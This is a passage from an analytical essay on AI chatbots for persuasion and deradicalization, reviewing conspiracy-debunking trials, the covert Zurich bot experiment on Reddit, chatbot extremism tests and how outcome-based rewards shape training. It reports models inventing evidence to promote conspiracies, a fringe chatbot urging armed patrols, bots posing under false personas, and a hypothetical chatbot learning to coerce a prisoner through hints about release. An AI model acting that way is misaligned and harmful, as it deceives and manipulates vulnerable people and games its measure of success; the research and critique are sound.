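This line of research began to grow quickly in 2024. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized this in one sentence, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, knowing that it was an AI. The researchers gave the model each person's stated reasons and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. The others talked to it about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. After the conversations, which took about eight minutes, everyone rated the same sentence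 again.

Participants' belief fell by about 20% after they argued with the chatbot. In the first of two studies, the drop was 16.8 points larger than in the comparison group, and 27% of those who argued with the chatbot ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. In the second study, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect in the first study had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months.

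The chatbot mostly offered evidence, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true. Many psychologists had thought that evidence would hardly matter because people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy emotional needs. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* mentions a later study in which people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the chatbot's focus on evidence.

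A few participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, and their belief in it did not fall significantly. The group is tiny, but we would hope for this result, because legitimate influence should not weaken true beliefs.

The effect was weaker among the participants who most resemble committed militants, those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell about 6 points more than the comparison group's, though the true difference could be close to zero.

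### Assassinations and antisemitism

A model can draw on decades of rebuttals to old conspiracy theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method on new ones, when hardly anyone knew the facts. They recruited 472 people within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and 1,042 within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed their suspicions with a chatbot, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest had an unrelated conversation.

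Belief fell about 7 points more after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated one, and about 6 points more than after the list. There was very little evidence about Trump's attacker, so the chatbot relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories. It more often advised people to wait for information or asked questions, such as what evidence would count against their suspicions. A chatbot could ask Martin similar questions about when violence is justified, since there may be no decisive fact to give him.

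The evidence of lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on his property. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked participants about a church shooting in Michigan and found no difference between the groups, though those who had debated the chatbot scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. The Kirk conversations had no effect on support for political violence, which was already near the bottom of the scale in all three groups.

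*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, came closer to testing a value. The trial, run in January 2025, included 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. A debunking conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reduced belief by 13 points more than an unrelated conversation, a fall of 16%. It also reduced belief by 9 points more than telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. This suggests that participants were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the warning alone made that answer equally clear.

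The researchers also asked how favourably participants saw Jews. Ratings did not change significantly across the whole sample, but they rose by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view. The campaign group ADL (2025), which supported the research, correctly reported this as a 25% increase. So for some people contempt may rest partly on a false belief and weaken along with it. The conversations were less effective at changing the beliefs of the most antisemitic participants, whose prejudice may have come before those beliefs.

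Rabb and colleagues estimated that about half of the initial change in both belief and favourability remained after a month. This estimate is based on people whose views had changed for any reason. A direct comparison of the groups showed a lasting effect on belief but not on favourability, perhaps because so few people were left to compare.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

The same kind of conversation can also strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which was first released in January 2026 and now covers four studies. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The chatbot then argued either for or against it, with permission to invent evidence.

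The first study had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. When the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, belief in it rose by 13.6 points, and when it argued against one, belief fell by 12.1 points. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. In the second study, the standard model, with its safeguards in place, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively.

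One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the chatbot supplied made-up evidence, and fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Such large swings suggest that none of these ratings reflected a settled conviction.

In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for the truth may therefore produce large changes more often, though it has no advantage on average.

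In the third study the researchers used the standard model again, but withdrew the permission to invent evidence and told it that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. The results of the three studies look like this:

| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
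| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the rise by roughly two-thirds and left the debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often arguing against the theory once it began setting out the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than before.

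A chatbot instructed to be accurate still raised belief in the conspiracy somewhat, because a true fact can mislead if the speaker leaves out the context, which psychologists call paltering. In the first study, belief rose by nearly 11 points even in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. An instruction to be accurate also does nothing to stop a person who controls the instructions and wants to mislead.

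The fourth study compared four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three developers had not.

### What successful persuasion leaves open

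Suppose a company tells Martin's probation service that its chatbot moves people's beliefs by 13 points in one conversation. A chatbot could produce that figure by informing people or by lying to them. A legitimate method might also fail, since a person can listen to an honest argument and reasonably remain unconvinced.

Asking clients what they thought of a conversation is a poor way to find out whether the chatbot was lying. In the first of the four studies, participants rated the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories as more collaborative than the one that argued against them, and rated its arguments as stronger. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, people rated the debunking chatbot higher, but only slightly.

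The corrections at the end of the experiments are more informative, because they come close to Christman's test of whether a person would keep a view after learning how he got it. In the first study, researchers told people who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second chatbot went through the false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth study, people who had heard the case against a conspiracy went through the same procedure, and their change of mind persisted. The second chatbot also gave new arguments, so this is not a pure test of endorsement. But a programme could similarly tell each client what the chatbot was trying to do and what it got wrong, then ask him about his views again.

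Accuracy is a useful standard in a dispute about aircraft trails, but it is less useful when Martin says that killing officials is justified, because no fact-checker can rate that claim true or false. A chatbot could push him either way without saying anything false, by choosing which deaths to mention.

### Which methods persuade, and the cost in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies.

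The most effective strategy was to give people plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points. Telling the chatbot only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points. Two other strategies did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens without judgment and exchanges personal stories. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

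Encouraging models to argue from evidence made them less accurate, even though it sounds like the most respectful method. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with the fact-heavy strategy, compared with 78% with the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move people by about 16 points while making 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

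The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. More likely, the models made more errors as they made more claims. If so, a developer might be able to remove the errors without losing much persuasive power. This fits the finding that instructing a model to be accurate did not weaken its debunking.

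The number of claims is also a concern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes the AI's advantage over human experts to the speed and quantity of the information it supplied. Martin can't check 22 claims in nine minutes. If he gives way because he can't keep up, he hasn't been through the same process as a man who argues with a mentor every week for eight months and can look things up in between. A chatbot could make just two points and ask him to come back when he has read about them, but it might then score worse in an experiment like this one.

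Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Klenk would call this manipulation, because the system chooses a reply by its expected effect and not by whether it gives the person a good reason.

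A change of opinion may also be a poor predictor of what someone will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. If the same is true of violence, a chatbot that improves Martin's answers on a questionnaire might not stop him from storing another box.

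### How much tailoring adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the common fear that an AI system will use personal information to find an argument that a particular person can't resist. They tailored replies in three ways: giving models the participant's opinion and his reasons for it, training models on personal data such as age and political party, and using the same data to select replies. On average, tailoring added 0.4 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

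This seems to conflict with the 2024 experiment, whose designers thought tailoring was essential, but by tailoring they meant only answering the evidence that a particular believer finds convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues' untailored chatbots could do this too, since they read whatever the person typed. Answering each person's own evidence probably matters a good deal. Rabb and colleagues found that 60% of the claims people made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory were each made by only one participant, so no prepared leaflet could answer them all. In the British experiments, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

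This is fairly good news for a deradicalization programme. Most of the persuasive effect appears to come from the respectful kind of tailoring, which takes a man's own reasons seriously, and a dossier on his background adds little. An agency that wants to give a chatbot Martin's prison file should have to show that the file helps.

A nine-minute chat about housing policy can't show how far a system could change someone's beliefs after a year of talking to him about his daughter. People may also defer to a machine that hasn't been told anything about them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested 407 people in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendations. They tended to side with the assistant even when it had no personal information to use.

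### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Unlike the participants in these experiments, users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview had not agreed to take part in research. People post an opinion on the forum and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich ran a secret experiment there between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the researchers' bots posted more than a thousand comments.

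In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) told users that the bots' personas included a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A second AI model guessed people's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories so that the bots could tailor their arguments. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to tailored ones without consulting it again.

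The researchers said that the forum's users had asked for arguments against their views, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. They also said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject important enough to justify doing so. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also described the risks as minimal, said that the project yielded "important insights", and promised to consult online communities before future experiments.

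The moderators replied that they would have refused permission and that people do not come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university then said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Swissinfo reported that an official was also concerned that the profiling might have broken data-protection law.

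The experiment meets some of the philosophers' criteria, since people had invited disagreement and could argue back or stop reading. But they could not easily have discovered who was influencing them, which makes the experiment manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. The invented lives also gave them false evidence, since an argument about sexual violence carries extra weight when it comes from someone who says he has survived it. The chatbot gave Martin false evidence in the same way when it posed as his old comrade. The experiment also fails two of Shaheed's factors, because people had not consented and a reasonable person would not have noticed the influence. It might still escape the EU's ban on manipulative AI, because the harm may not count as significant.

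The researchers were probably right that they could not have run this study openly on a forum that bans AI comments. But the 2024 experiment produced large changes in belief among people who knew they were talking to an AI, so a programme has little reason to think it must hide that its chatbot is one.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion on people who knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive material. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for everyday tasks for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot subtly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which is almost nothing. In another group,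 a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations.

Forty per cent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never came across the subject, even after the researchers added features that steered conversations towards the economy. The others mostly got a passing mention. The group also seems to have noticed something, because it rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did and was less willing to keep using it.

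A false comrade might still succeed, since he would argue at length and hide only who he was. But the result shows how much the other experiments depend on people sitting down to discuss a subject researchers chose. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, but a public chatbot that waited for believers to turn up would achieve far less in the population as a whole.

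### From paid volunteers to prisoners

Participants in these experiments were volunteers, usually paid, who lost nothing by disagreeing with the chatbot. Martin might lose his freedom if he disagreed, and that risk alone could change his answers as much as the chatbot changed theirs.

Most of the measures also concern facts, such as who shot whom, or opinions on policy, rather than values. A man can accept every correction about what the other side did in the war and still think that killing the driver was right. The favourability ratings in the antisemitism trial come closer to values, as does the experiment with the supposedly neutral ethics coach.

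Very few participants could have been committed to violence. Costello and colleagues note that their 2024 sample may not represent people who are active in conspiracy groups, and support for political violence in the Kirk experiment was already too low to fall much further. Developers have tried chatbots on simulated extremists, which avoids having to find real extremists but can't show how they would respond.

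Prison officials could remove the obstacle that Velez and colleagues ran into by scheduling an hour with the chatbot and penalising anyone who stayed away. Prisoners would then hear the arguments, but they would lack the freedom to leave that every volunteer in these experiments had.

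## Tests and pilots of chatbots for extremism and resettlement

In two tests from 2026, a researcher or a second AI model played a person attracted to extremist ideas, and judges scored the chatbots' replies. Services for real people are less developed. A company that refers chatbot users to helplines is planning a service for people drawn to extremism, and a few smaller projects have worked with people at risk, their families, or women leaving prison.

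### The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of ten chatbots

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested how ten chatbots replied to people who brought them hateful ideas. Six were general-purpose chatbots, three were companions, which play the part of a friend or partner, and the tenth, Arya, belongs to Gab, a fringe social network popular with far-right extremists. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, ran the tests with a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute.

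The conversations covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, each in three phases. In the priming phase, the user was curious or aggrieved but did not yet hold extremist views. In the reinforcement phase, he held them firmly, and in the behavioural escalation phase, he wanted to act on them. An analyst playing the user opened with two fixed messages, then followed a loose script for up to ten messages in total. In one priming conversation, the analyst began by asking why African and South Asian migrants "refuse to integrate". In the escalation version, the analyst asked for "concrete steps" against "demographic suicide". Two analysts held each conversation separately, for a total of 180 conversations and about 1,800 replies.

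Both analysts then coded every reply by type and scored its risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical). The types included "uncritical validation", which accepts what the user says, and "active intervention", which refutes it or sets a boundary. The analysts settled most disagreements by discussion and averaged their scores in fewer than a hundred cases.

| Chatbot | Type | Average risk | Replies scored 4 or 5, out of about 180 |
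|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| Grok | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |

Excluding Arya, about one reply in 30 was high-risk, and the three companions produced 33 of those 54 replies. Companions averaged 2.0 and general-purpose chatbots 1.5. But Dukić and colleagues had given the companions characters with traits such as "judgement-free", "edgy" and loyal. A companion with that character who goes along with a misogynist is partly following instructions, so the gap may be weaker evidence about companions in general than it seems. They also advise caution because they tested so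 few systems. The ranking will soon be out of date because it is based on models such as ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

Average risk among the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 on the first reply to 2.1 on the tenth. Claude's score didn't change, while Nomi's rose by 1.5 points. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes Nomi at the end of a conversation about feminism: "I will no longer defend feminism." Dukić and colleagues suggest that a model's early caution weakens as the conversation grows, or that its design favours agreeing with the user. The method may also have contributed, because analysts could write their own follow-up messages wherever a chatbot had started to give way, so the later messages may have been harder to handle.

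The researchers had expected firmer replies as the user came closer to acting, but average risk was about the same in all three phases. They also report that no chatbot encouraged violence and that even Arya argued against it. That seems too favorable to Arya, which told a user worried about crime by migrants to "Arm your household now" and form a patrol of "trusted White men". The researchers did label this kind of advice "paramilitarism", and found it in 26 of Arya's replies.

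### What the scores reward

Replies that refuted the user and added detailed guidance or sources of support got the best average score, 1.2, and were long, averaging 441 words. But the scoring guide gives a 1 to replies that reject the user's harmful premises, so refutations were bound to score well. The result doesn't show that refuting people makes them less dangerous.

A good counsellor might score rather badly on this scale. When Martin's probation officer told him, "You don't want to be the man who doesn't ask," she didn't reject anything he had said. An analyst might well have given her a 2, described in the guide as having "limited protective value", or a 3 for missing a chance to interrupt him. Research on motivational interviewing suggests that her reply would keep him talking, while 441 words of rebuttal might make him defend his views harder. But the experiments on conspiracy theories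 suggest that a detailed answer to his own evidence could persuade him. We can't tell from the scores which would happen.

The analysts also labelled the kinds of harm in the 216 high-risk replies. The second most common label, applied to 68 of them, was "political action", which covers encouraging the user to take *lawful* action, such as protesting, against a perceived threat. A reply may deserve a bad score if it encourages someone to protest because of a racist lie. But if Martin gave up storing weapons and stood for the local council instead, most people would call that a success, even if they hated his policies.

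The Institute's definition of extremism includes non-violent movements, so its researchers aimed to do more than prevent violence. They are entitled to that aim when they criticise companies' products. But if a state used the same scale to judge a chatbot for prisoners, it would be grading the chatbot partly on whether it talked prisoners out of lawful opinions.

### The Elevate benchmark

People agree more easily on how chatbots should handle the worst material. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports on whether models will try to talk someone into extreme positions. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to do this in about a quarter of cases when the topic was plainly harmful. Two later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, almost never did, though Google's Gemini had got worse. It is easy to grade a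 refusal to argue for mass murder, but much harder to say what a chatbot should do for an angry person who hasn't mentioned violence.

The Christchurch Call Foundation took on that harder problem with Elevate, a test that covers the period when someone's motive for violence may be forming, before they plan an attack. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviews Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, whose team tested 11 chatbots.

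*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes a procedure for testing chatbots. The team writes messages like those a vulnerable person might send, and a panel that includes practitioners who have worked directly with people leaving violent extremism checks that they are realistic. A simulated user then holds a long conversation with the chatbot, and judges score the whole conversation. The team planned to compare human judges with AI ones, treating the experts' verdicts as the standard.

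There are two kinds of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios, the user mainly wants information, and the chatbot should notice the risk and refuse or answer only part of the question. In "expression" scenarios, the user mainly airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more ideological. The foundation held workshops with governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and chose the three criteria that participants agreed on most. The most basic is avoiding ideological escalation, which means a chatbot should never endorse ideologically motivated harm or be the first to mention it.

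A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges fail it. Rice told Jankowicz that the team didn't require unanimity because people disagree about where harm begins. People disagreed about this in the workshops, and the judges did too. "I don't think we've got it perfect the first time around," she said.

Majority voting is a reasonable way to compare products, but it hides how close the vote was. A chatbot fails whether three of five judges fail it or all five do. The vote is probably closest when the user says something that many people consider a legitimate opinion. The foundation could address this by publishing the share of judges who failed each conversation.

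The exploration scenarios raise a different difficulty. Suppose Martin has begun to doubt his old group and asks a chatbot how the group's leaders justified killing civilians. A new recruit might ask exactly the same question. Refusing to answer either of them is safer with the recruit, but it leaves Martin without help in questioning the group.

### ThroughLine's planned service

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company, to find support for users who need help, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, published in April 2026. When the AI companies' systems flag someone as at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine finds a suitable service nearby from its list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker, wants it to cover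 violent extremism too.

The plan would direct people who show violent extremist tendencies on ChatGPT to a chatbot developed with experts and to mental health services run by people. ThroughLine was discussing the project with the Christchurch Call, which would provide guidance. An adviser to the Call also hoped to offer the tool to parents, carers and moderators of gaming forums. ThroughLine was already testing the technology but had not set a release date.

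Taylor had not decided what would happen after the referral. He told Reuters that follow-up might include alerting the authorities to dangerous users, and that any decision would consider the risk of provoking someone. He thought it was a mistake just to cut people off, because if a chatbot ends the conversation when someone reveals a crisis, nobody knows it happened and the person may still have no support.

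In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, gave governments a reason to want AI companies to alert police to potential violence. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police, although its safety team had recommended doing so, according to Windeler and Rice. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* points out that American companies had to report child sexual abuse material but had no legal duty to report potential violence, so OpenAI was applying its own threshold. Dukić and colleagues want a law that narrowly defines when a company must or may report a credible and imminent threat.

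ThroughLine's users would not choose to be flagged. The AI company would decide who showed signs of extremism, and ThroughLine and its advisers would decide the chatbot's goals. A user could presumably ignore the referral, which makes it much milder than a compulsory course. But if the chatbot can alert the police, the user needs to know that before he starts talking. Otherwise Martin might confide that he is tempted to store a box for his old comrade, and be sent back to prison for asking for help. If the chatbot tells him at the start that it reports only threats of serious harm, he can decide what to say. Some people will then say less, which makes it harder to protect the public.

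### How many alarms would be false

The case for alerts also depends on how often they would be wrong. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are at risk of committing violence. The company builds a detector that flags 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

- Of the 1,000 people at risk, the detector flags 900 and misses 100.
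- Of the other 99,999,000, it flags 0.1%, which is about 100,000 people.
- In total it flags about 100,900 people, of whom 900 are at risk. That is less than 1%.

There are so many harmless users that even a good detector with a tiny error rate flags many of them by mistake. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, there would still be 10,000 false alarms, and only about 8% of the flagged people would be at risk.

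Human reviewers could greatly improve the results. If they read all 100,900 cases, correctly kept 90% of the people at risk and cleared 99% of the others, they would be left with 810 people at risk and about 1,000 who are not. At ten minutes a case, this would take nearly 17,000 hours, or roughly ten people working for a year, which a large company can afford. The calculation assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's. In practice they would be reading the same messages, so a joke or a piece of fiction that the detector wrongly flagged might mislead them too.

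Whether 99% false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If each is shown a helpline number, briefly annoying or puzzling 100,000 people may be worth it to reach 900. Sending the police to all of them would be indefensible. A chatbot that tries to change their minds falls in between. A student writing a dissertation on jihadism, or a man who is merely furious about immigration, would be put in a conversation designed to alter their views. They should at least be told why and be able to leave without consequences.

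Using a detector on people already convicted of terrorism would raise a different problem. A far larger share of them are at risk, which makes a given alarm more likely to be correct, but they also have innocent reasons to talk about violence because their probation officers regularly raise the subject. Suppose, in another invented example, that 20 of 200 people on licence are at risk, and the detector again catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It would flag 18 people correctly and 36 by mistake. Two-thirds of its alarms would be false, and each false alarm could send someone back to prison.

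### Who asks for the conversation

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tried reaching extremists online before chatbots could. In its Counter Conversations project, which it wrote about in 2018, people directly contacted individuals who showed signs of radicalisation online. Dukić and colleagues cite this work to support their view that one-to-one conversations matter more in radicalisation than general exposure to violent material. The Institute set the goal, and the people it contacted had not asked for the conversation but were free not to answer.

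An unrequested message can be respectful, and it may be the only way to reach someone who would never ring a helpline. Much depends on whether the sender explains who he is and why he is writing. If he pretends to have found the person by chance, he is close to the false comrade who befriended Martin. Software would make such contact much cheaper, so an agency that once wrote to a few hundred people could write to everyone its detector flagged.

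The chatbot of CAPRI, a French centre for preventing radicalisation, is for families. A mother who uses a service like this has chosen it and has her own goal, such as learning how to talk to her son. Her son has had no say, but he can hardly object if she gets advice on staying in touch with him. He could reasonably object if a chatbot coached her in changing his opinions without his noticing, or passed what she said about him to the police. The planned ThroughLine tool would raise the same issue if parents used it.

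LindaBot, a resettlement chatbot, is further from deradicalization. Its makers designed it with women leaving prison, who therefore had some say in its purpose. A resettlement chatbot need not be designed around any view of what its users should believe. Someone who needs a flat, a doctor or an explanation of her licence conditions can set the goal herself and tell fairly quickly whether the answer helped. The review of 17 programmes for people already involved in extremism also found that practical help worked better than challenging ideology. So practical help seems a sensible place to start with chatbots in prisons and probation, even for people like Martin.

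How much choice people have also depends on how an agency uses the software. If Martin opens a housing chatbot on his own phone, he is using it by choice. But if his probation officer makes him use it every week and reads the transcripts, he may not mention that the only friend offering him a sofa to sleep on is his old comrade.

Dukić and colleagues propose that the British government support pilots in which people supervise a chatbot. The chatbot would have modest tasks, such as calming a conversation at an early stage or helping sort requests for support. Frontline practitioners would help develop it, independent evaluators would test it, and people it treated badly could seek redress. The researchers argue that it could relieve services such as Prevent, Britain's counter-radicalisation scheme, which have many cases and too few staff.

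These are sensible conditions, but a pilot also needs an agreed goal. The researchers want developers to train and test the chatbot on established prevention materials, some from the Institute itself. An independent evaluator should therefore be free to use a different measure of success. Participants should also be able to turn down the chatbot and still see a person. Otherwise an understaffed service could easily end up offering everyone only the chatbot.

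### What simulated users cannot show

The researchers' case for pilots rests partly on Claude, which they call the only model that consistently de-escalated conversations. But the user was played by an analyst who was never angry and would have sent the next message whatever Claude wrote. The test therefore can't show that a real person would have calmed down, though it does show that Claude kept challenging the user and recognised where the conversation was heading, which not every chatbot did.

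Tests with simulated users are better at exposing bad chatbots than at identifying good ones. We don't need a real extremist to see that a chatbot shouldn't tell frightened people to form an armed patrol. A good reply is harder to judge without a real user, because its value depends largely on what that person does after reading it.

An analyst testing a chatbot sends all ten messages, but a real user who feels insulted by the third reply can close the window and open Arya, which was in both Apple's and Google's app stores by February 2026. Reuters cites New York University research that found extremist sympathisers moved to less regulated services such as Telegram when platforms tightened moderation. A chatbot might refute every claim and score excellently in a test, yet lose most of its intended users by the fourth message in real use.

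Ten messages may also be too few to reveal harm that builds up over a long relationship. The man behind the 2021 Windsor attack, who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika. Dukić and colleagues report that the chatbot never explicitly advocated terrorism but kept affirming him while his fantasy grew into a belief that the killing would be a moral act. Judges who read any ten of those messages might have found nothing worse than excessive warmth.

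Researchers could build simulated users that talk for months, take offence and change their minds. But they would have to decide in advance what offends and persuades such a person, which is what they were hoping to learn. The panel behind Elevate can confirm that a message sounds like something a vulnerable person would write, but predicting how that person would react to the chatbot's answer is much harder.

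A simulated user also has no values of his own to lose, and no life in which to act on new ones. Nobody can ask him a year later whether he approves of what the chatbot did. A developer could write a simulated Martin who renounces violence after six good replies or after sixty, and either result would only show us how the developer had imagined him.

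## What an AI system learns when it is rewarded for changing minds

A developer who has built a simulated Martin can use him to train a chatbot as well as test it. The chatbot talks to him thousands of times, and the developer rewards it for the conversations that go well. What it learns depends on how the developer decides which conversations went well.

### How feedback trains a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Developers usually then train it on examples of good replies, and then with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same message, a grader scores each one, and a training program adjusts the model so that replies with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. The grader can be a person, a program that checks the answer to a sum, or a second model that imitates people's judgments.

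An AI system can be rewarded for how far the person changed (an outcome reward) or for how it conducted the conversation (a process reward). An agency that has to show results will be tempted to use the outcome reward, because a questionnaire to measure the change is cheap and ministers will ask about the score.

Suppose Martin is back in prison for breaking a licence condition. He answers questions about political violence before and after each conversation with a chatbot, which is rewarded for lowering his extremism score. When the chatbot discusses his reasons honestly, the score falls by 6 points. When it hints that his release depends on his answers, the score falls by 12. In one training round of eight conversations, the chatbot happens to drop the hint once, so the average fall is 6.75 points. Training makes hints more likely because the fall in that conversation was 5.25 points above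 average. It makes honest discussion slightly less likely because the fall in each of the other seven was 0.75 below. After enough rounds, the chatbot will make this threat nearly every time, even though nobody told it to.

The honest conversation might have changed Martin's mind a little, while the hint might not have changed it at all. Both would earn the same reward, because the program calculates it from Martin's answers, and a frightened man's answers may be what Kelman called compliance. A perfect measure of belief would solve that problem, but the chatbot would still earn its reward if it changed Martin's mind with an invented story about a repentant comrade.

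### Whose values should judge the change

One response is to reward the chatbot for doing what Martin himself wants. But the chatbot can change what he wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step to collect as much reward as possible, and let the reward depend on the person's current state of mind. Their version has these parts:

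- *s* is the state of the world, such as where Martin lives and who writes to him.
- *θ* is his "cognitive state", meaning his values, beliefs and emotions at that moment.
- *a* is an action, such as a message from the chatbot.
- *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to a new state of the world and a new state of mind.
- *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is how good that step is, as judged by someone in state of mind *θ*.

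The same message can therefore get two scores from Martin, one from before he changed and one from after, and the designer has to choose which to use.

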